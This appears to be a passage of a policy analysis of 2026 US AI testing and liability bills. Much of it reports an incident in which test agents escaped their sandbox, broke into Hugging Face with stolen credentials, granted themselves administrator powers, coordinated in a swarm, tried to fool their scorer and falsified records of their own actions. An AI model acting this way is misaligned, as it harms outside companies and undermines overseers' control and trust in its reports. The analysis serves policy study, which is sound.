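The order probably made the bill harder to pass. A Republican senator who wanted the government to test advanced models could now support the president's program instead of voting to compel companies to take part. The order also did not name a role for the Energy Department in the testing, but three days later Trump told the Secretary of Energy and other officials to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI.

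### Export controls on two models

The administration also imposed mandatory restrictions. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for all users. Commerce allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

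Five Democratic senators later described these events in a letter, which Senator Mark Warner's office published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). According to the letter, the department cited an undisclosed national security concern. The senators wrote that this concern was "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding", but did not say who described it that way. They accepted that the government may have had real security concerns, but objected that companies could not predict when it would step in or by what standard. They asked for a framework in law, but did not mention S. 2938.

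Commerce used its export powers, so Trump's statement about licensing, which applies only to section 3 of the order, did not prevent the directive. The directive kept a model off the market for eighteen days, which the Energy Department could not do under S. 2938 to a developer that had complied with its requests. The bill would not have prevented the directive either, because it does not limit the government's other powers. Anthropic could have met all of the Energy Secretary's requests and still had to switch off both models.

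## July to December 2026: agent incidents, a request for a vote and the end of the Congress

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hawley and Blumenthal cited incidents of this kind when they asked for a vote on S. 2938 in September. The break-in fits the bill's definition of an adverse AI incident well. But OpenAI had never released the model that did most of the damage, and the bill does much less about unreleased models than about those on sale.

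### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into software and retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do without them. According to OpenAI's 26 August technical report, a research model used only by its staff was responsible for much of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold, played a smaller part.

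From 8 July, agents reached the internet through a service that was supposed to supply them only with software packages. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online and used them to get into the company's systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data.

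METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, all meant to work alone, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had worked out how to produce the flags anyway, but believed that the scoring software would check how they had got them, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scorer. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

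Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI could have caught the problem sooner. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents probing the internal network, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July but resumed its hacking tests two days later. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the attack a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

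### Which parts of the bill's definition fit

Of the bill's seven kinds of loss of control, the agents' behavior most clearly matches operating beyond the scope people intended. Agents joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside their tasks, and one described it in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized". They also got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, which looks like breaking the operators' rules and behaving contrary to instructions.

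The item on altering safety constraints also fits, because agents gave themselves administrator powers over the package service and changed its settings. OpenAI later removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. The agents' goals had also drifted from OpenAI's intended goal of solving the tasks. Many tried to fool the scorer instead, and some stopped working on their own tasks to help what they called the "swarm".

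It is less clear whether the agents subverted oversight. They looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found successful small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated. But they were trying to deceive an automated scorer, and the bill's definition of scheming requires deception of "human designers or operators". A lawyer could answer that people also rely on the records to find out what an agent did. The remaining item, unpredictable behavior harmful to humanity, seems too strong a description of a break-in at one company.

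The program could therefore easily count the attack as an adverse AI incident, but estimating the likelihood of such an attack would be much harder. METR reported that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If the total was 30,000, the 700 attackers were about 2.3% of them. But they did not decide independently, because an agent that found the message board also found tools, credentials and other agents asking for help. A standardized test of one agent at a time could miss this behavior almost completely. To measure it, the Department would have to run large groups of agents together, which is more expensive and, as OpenAI's experience showed, more dangerous.

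### Why the bar on deployment would not have applied

S. 2938 forbids developers to deploy a system while out of compliance. It defines deployment as "an action taken by" the developer to give access to the system outside the developer's custody. OpenAI's agents reached other companies' computers, but OpenAI gave no outsider access to the research model. Even if a model copied its own weights to a stranger's server, this would arguably not be deployment, because nobody at the company had chosen to release it.

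GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, so the bar would have applied to it if OpenAI had used more than 10^26 operations to train it. But OpenAI could have complied by taking part in the program and answering the Secretary's requests. A developer stays in compliance even if its system misbehaves during a test.

The duty to take part might have covered the research model. If Sol was above the threshold, OpenAI would already have been a covered developer in July and would have had to hand over materials on request. OpenAI could have objected that the research model was not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" because the company never meant to release it. However, those words are in the definition of a covered developer, not the definition of an advanced AI system. Once Sol had made OpenAI a covered developer, the Secretary could have argued that the research model, which OpenAI describes as comparable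 in scale to Sol, was another of its advanced systems.

OpenAI might reply that "the" advanced AI system in section 4(a) means only the system that brought the developer into the program. The Secretary's reading seems to me to fit the bill's purpose better, because under OpenAI's reading a company could keep its most capable models out of the Department's reach by never selling them.

All of this would have required the Secretary to ask. The bill does not make developers report incidents, so the Department would probably have learned about the attack when everyone else did. If it had a standing request for incident records, it might have received the late-May observations about six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI's own leaders had not grasped the importance of those observations, and an official reading the same records might not have either.

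The bill would have been more useful for the investigation afterwards. METR's investigators, two of its own staff and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, worked at OpenAI for six days at the company's invitation. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact any non-public information, although they reported that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. They acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some of their judgment calls. Under the bill, the Secretary could have demanded the records without an invitation, but the Department would not have had to publish its findings, as METR did.

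OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. The Secretary could not have ordered this under S. 2938, which has no procedure for shutting down a system inside a company.

The attack also suggests that the Department's own tests could be risky. OpenAI's agents escaped from an evaluation of dangerous abilities run with reduced safeguards, and the program would run such evaluations on several companies' models. The bill has the program recommend containment protocols but sets no containment standard for its own work. Running the evaluation on computers with no internet connection would have prevented this attack, and the Department already has such computers for classified work. It would be sensible to use them for hacking tests, whether or not the tests are classified.

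### The ATOMIC Act

On 27 July, six days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, introduced a narrower testing bill in the House with Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat. U.S. Congress' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9965, but its sponsors call it the ATOMIC Act. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reported that the Secretary of Energy and the Department's nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, would set up the program.

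The ATOMIC Act resembles the bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate, and the name of its program, the "Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program", differs by one word. But it covers only nuclear risks, and the attack on Hugging Face would not count as an "AI nuclear incident". Deseret News (2026) reported that such incidents would include a system producing instructions that could help someone build a nuclear weapon, revealing restricted nuclear data, or scheming in connection with nuclear weapons or facilities.

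| | S. 2938 | ATOMIC Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Loss of control, weapons, infrastructure, scheming, civil liberties, competition and jobs | Nuclear weapons, materials, facilities and data |
| Who must take part | Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years, and possibly others |
| Trade secrets | No protection in the bill | Protection for trade secrets and proprietary information |
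| First report to Congress | Within 360 days, with recommended licensing requirements | Within a year, with advice on whether Congress should legislate further |
| Duration | Seven years | Seven years |

Accounts of the ATOMIC Act differ on which companies it covers. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026) mentions only the $2 billion threshold. Deseret News wrote that a company would qualify by investing that much or by using "an enormous amount of compute", and that the bill defines advanced AI by the figure 10^26. The accounts would be consistent if a company must have spent the money and the program tests only its systems above the compute threshold, but this is a guess. The newspaper also gave the threshold as 10^26 operations "per second", which is probably a slip, since a cluster of 30,000 chips, each doing 4×10^14 operations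 a second, would be about eight million times too slow to reach it.

If developers must meet the investment test to be covered, it would exempt some that S. 2938 covers. By Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $98 million, so a company could do twenty such runs before reaching $2 billion, not counting salaries and failed experiments. An advantage of the test is that spending remains as good a guide to a company's size when training methods improve, whereas a fixed compute threshold can miss increasingly capable models.

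Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, told Deseret News that testing the largest developers would in effect test smaller ones, because many small developers train their models on larger models' answers. This is only partly right. Tests of a large model may show what knowledge a smaller one could have learned from it, but not whether the smaller one refuses to share that knowledge.

The ATOMIC Act avoids several of the objections to S. 2938. It assigns the work to the agency with the most relevant expertise, does not require nuclear scientists to assess labor markets, and promises to protect what companies submit. It also lets the Department conclude that no further law is necessary. Caprio said the program was "not putting guardrails" on AI and that the discussion of guardrails would come later. Neither the sponsors' announcement nor Deseret News mentions nationalization, a daily fine or a ban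 on release.

These differences could make the ATOMIC Act easier to pass, but also make it a poor substitute for S. 2938. Many members concerned about AI agents worry mostly about hacking, and the nuclear program would test for hacking only if it involved nuclear facilities or weapons. Congress could pass both bills, but it would then have to decide whether the Department should run two programs or make the nuclear one part of the other.

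### The request for a vote

In September, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to press for a vote on S. 2938. According to Solender, who reported the letter on 15 September, they argued that incidents of "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about whether agents could damage the country's computer systems, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

The Hugging Face attack directly supports that last claim, because it began during an industry-led evaluation. But S. 2938 would not have stopped OpenAI from running the evaluation or required it to use a better sandbox. The program could have advised OpenAI on containment, but OpenAI could have ignored the advice. The stronger argument for the bill is that the government would have had the power to examine the models, and staff who understood them, when the attack came to light.

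The timing helped the senators, because in the week before the letter several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly said they feared their companies' products could threaten human survival. LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that OpenAI had begun lobbying Congress on 9 September for mandatory national safety requirements. However, the company did not endorse S. 2938, and its plans included "industry-led standards" developed with other AI companies.

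House Speaker Mike Johnson and President Trump had both commented on AI regulation in general just before Solender's report, though neither was replying directly to the letter. On 13 September, Johnson told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation" and signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the elections. The next day, Trump wrote on social media that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX". Together, their comments meant that the bill could not become law before the elections, even if the Senate passed it.

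Hawley's bill also had competition in the Senate. LaCasse described talks on a different AI safety bill among Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Republican majority leader from South Dakota. People familiar with the talks thought that this other bill was the only realistic chance of passing AI safety legislation before the elections. Hawley most needed Cruz, who controlled the committee's agenda, and Thune, who controlled the Senate's, but both were working on the other bill.

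Supporters of voluntary testing could point to the framework that Trump had ordered in June, but the administration had not published it. More than two dozen advocates asked for its release, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to get it. Their complaint is a reasonable argument for putting the rules in a statute, which anyone can read. The same complaint would apply to parts of S. 2938, which would let the Department keep its test methods and results secret.

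### The hearing on 30 September

Hawley did not control the Commerce Committee, but he chaired a subcommittee of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. In September he announced an investigation into OpenAI's role in the attack and sent its chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions to answer by 1 October. On 30 September the subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks".

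Chris Painter, METR's president, testified that agents could complete tasks that would take human experts days. He said they worked too fast and did too much for people to supervise them in detail, so companies relied on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Painter urged companies and the government to tell the public more about what models can do, how well safeguards work, and what incidents have occurred. Several senators supported more public reporting. S. 2938 would not be enough to achieve this, because it sends information to the Department and Congress but gives the public no right to see it.

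The White House had just offered another alternative to a law, an accord that leading AI companies signed with Trump on 29 September. It contained voluntary safety commitments, which Trump called "morally binding". Blumenthal told the hearing that companies could choose to stop being morally bound. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, also said voluntary measures were not enough to protect critical infrastructure.

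The Republicans were divided. MeriTalk reported that Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged concerns about AI but did not want the country to fall behind China, and that Rick Scott of Florida repeatedly stressed competitiveness. Hawley focused on making companies pay for the damage their agents cause. He said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, and objected to executives who warned of that threat while seeking an antitrust exemption and a role in writing the rules.

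The hearing ended without agreement on next steps. It could not have advanced S. 2938, because the bill was before a different committee.

### Liability and testing

About a week later, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to companies and people responsible for AI agents. According to MeriTalk, the bill would cover operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US and state attorneys general could also sue to block operators and developers involved in hacking offenses.

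OpenAI both developed and ran the agents, and it knew they might be able to hack because it was testing that ability. If this law had been in force in July, a case against OpenAI as a developer would therefore probably have depended on whether its safeguards were reasonable, and a jury could plausibly have decided either way. Prosecutors would have pointed to the alarm on 27 June and the decision to resume testing on 7 July. OpenAI would have answered that it had isolated the agents, repaired the weaknesses it knew about, and could not have anticipated an attack through a previously unknown flaw.

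OpenAI would have owed nothing under S. 2938 for the attack itself, however careless the company had been, because that bill penalizes developers only for withholding materials or releasing a system while out of compliance. The Hawley–Murphy bill would penalize a developer for failing to guard against hacking.

The bills could work well together. Suppose the Department reported in March that a model had completed a simulated attack on a company's network in six of ten attempts. If the model's agents then broke into a bank in June, the developer could hardly claim that it had no reason to know they could hack. Liability would also give developers a reason to follow the Department's recommendations, which S. 2938 does not do. The liability bill's sponsors have not mentioned a compute threshold, so the bill might also cover smaller models that the testing program would miss.

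Liability would be a poor replacement for testing, though. Courts mostly act after somebody has suffered harm, and damages could not make up for a large enough disaster. The Hawley–Murphy bill also covers only hacking. It would not apply if a model gave a terrorist a usable recipe for a nerve agent, whereas the Department's testers might have found the problem before anyone used the recipe.

The two approaches are in some tension. A developer that could face prosecution has a reason to investigate its own failures quietly, or not at all. It might also fight the Secretary's requests if prosecutors could use the answers, and S. 2938 has no rule on whether they could. The risk of prosecution makes a power to compel disclosure more valuable, but it would probably make the program less cooperative than Hawley and Blumenthal hoped.

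Hawley does not seem to have given up on testing. He was pressing for a vote on S. 2938 only two weeks before the hearing, and his interest in liability was not new. The week he introduced S. 2938, he also backed S. 2937, which would create a federal product-liability framework for AI systems, according to the text on Congress.wiki. Still, by October he was putting most of his public effort into liability, while S. 2938 had not received a vote and needed his attention.

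### The elections and the last weeks of the Congress

On 3 November, Democrats won control of both chambers of the next Congress. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their choice, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of pending proposals by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

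The old Congress keeps its powers until 3 January 2027, and its members can still add proposals to bills they expect to pass. The annual defense bill is the most obvious candidate. Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, both supported using it to restrict exports of AI chips. Lau and colleagues named four measures whose provisions lawmakers were trying to add, and S. 2938 was not among them.

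Senators could in theory add the program to either of two other bills before the Senate. On 9 November, they voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits and data centers' electricity costs. They could still amend that bill before a final vote. Three days later, Senate appropriators released a Homeland Security spending proposal with at least $5 million for AI-assisted security tests. But those tests would help civilian agencies protect their own systems, and would not give the Energy Department access to companies' models.

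There is no sign that anyone has tried to add S. 2938 to any of these bills, or that the Commerce Committee has voted on it. As of early December, it therefore seems almost certain to lapse on 3 January. Neither chamber has voted on the bill, so a lapse would not mean that Congress had rejected the idea, but the sponsors would have to restart the legislative process and collect cosponsors again.

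### What reintroduction would require

Neither Hawley nor Blumenthal was up for election in 2026, so either could introduce the text again in January. Blumenthal would be in the majority, so he might be the better lead sponsor. The bill would probably return to the Commerce Committee, where Cruz would no longer be chairman and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, would be his likely successor. Cantwell has a bill with Todd Young on CAISI and has written a framework that would require developers to report serious safety incidents promptly. To win her support, the sponsors might have to add incident reporting or give CAISI a role.

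On the Senate floor, 56 Democrats and Hawley would make 57 votes, three short of the 60 needed to end debate. Finding three more Republicans seems possible, but overriding a veto would be much harder, and Trump has repeatedly rejected proposals for more AI regulation. If every Democrat voted to override and all members were present, supporters would need 11 Republicans in the Senate, including Hawley, and up to 31 in the House. Unless Trump changed his mind, the program would probably have to be part of a larger bill that he wanted to sign.

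The sponsors would also be competing with newer bills that do more. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in the House on 10 November. It would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release. MeriTalk reported that the NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and that developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

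That design addresses two complaints about S. 2938, which gives the Department no deadline and lets developers ignore its findings. Senators who want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model may prefer it. Those who object to government approval can still support Hawley and Blumenthal's bill as the milder option. However, the reviews would cover a narrower set of subjects, namely serious cyber threats and chemical, biological and radiological weapons. MeriTalk's account does not mention tests for scheming or economic effects.

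The FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in the House, deals more directly with what happened in July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". It is doubtful that the Hugging Face attack would have met that standard, but the power would have applied to a model that OpenAI never meant to release. In November, Trahan was revising the bill to expand incident reporting, and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The FRONTIER Act already had 11 cosponsors from both parties, while Hawley's S. 2938 had only two, Blumenthal and, since March, Blackburn.
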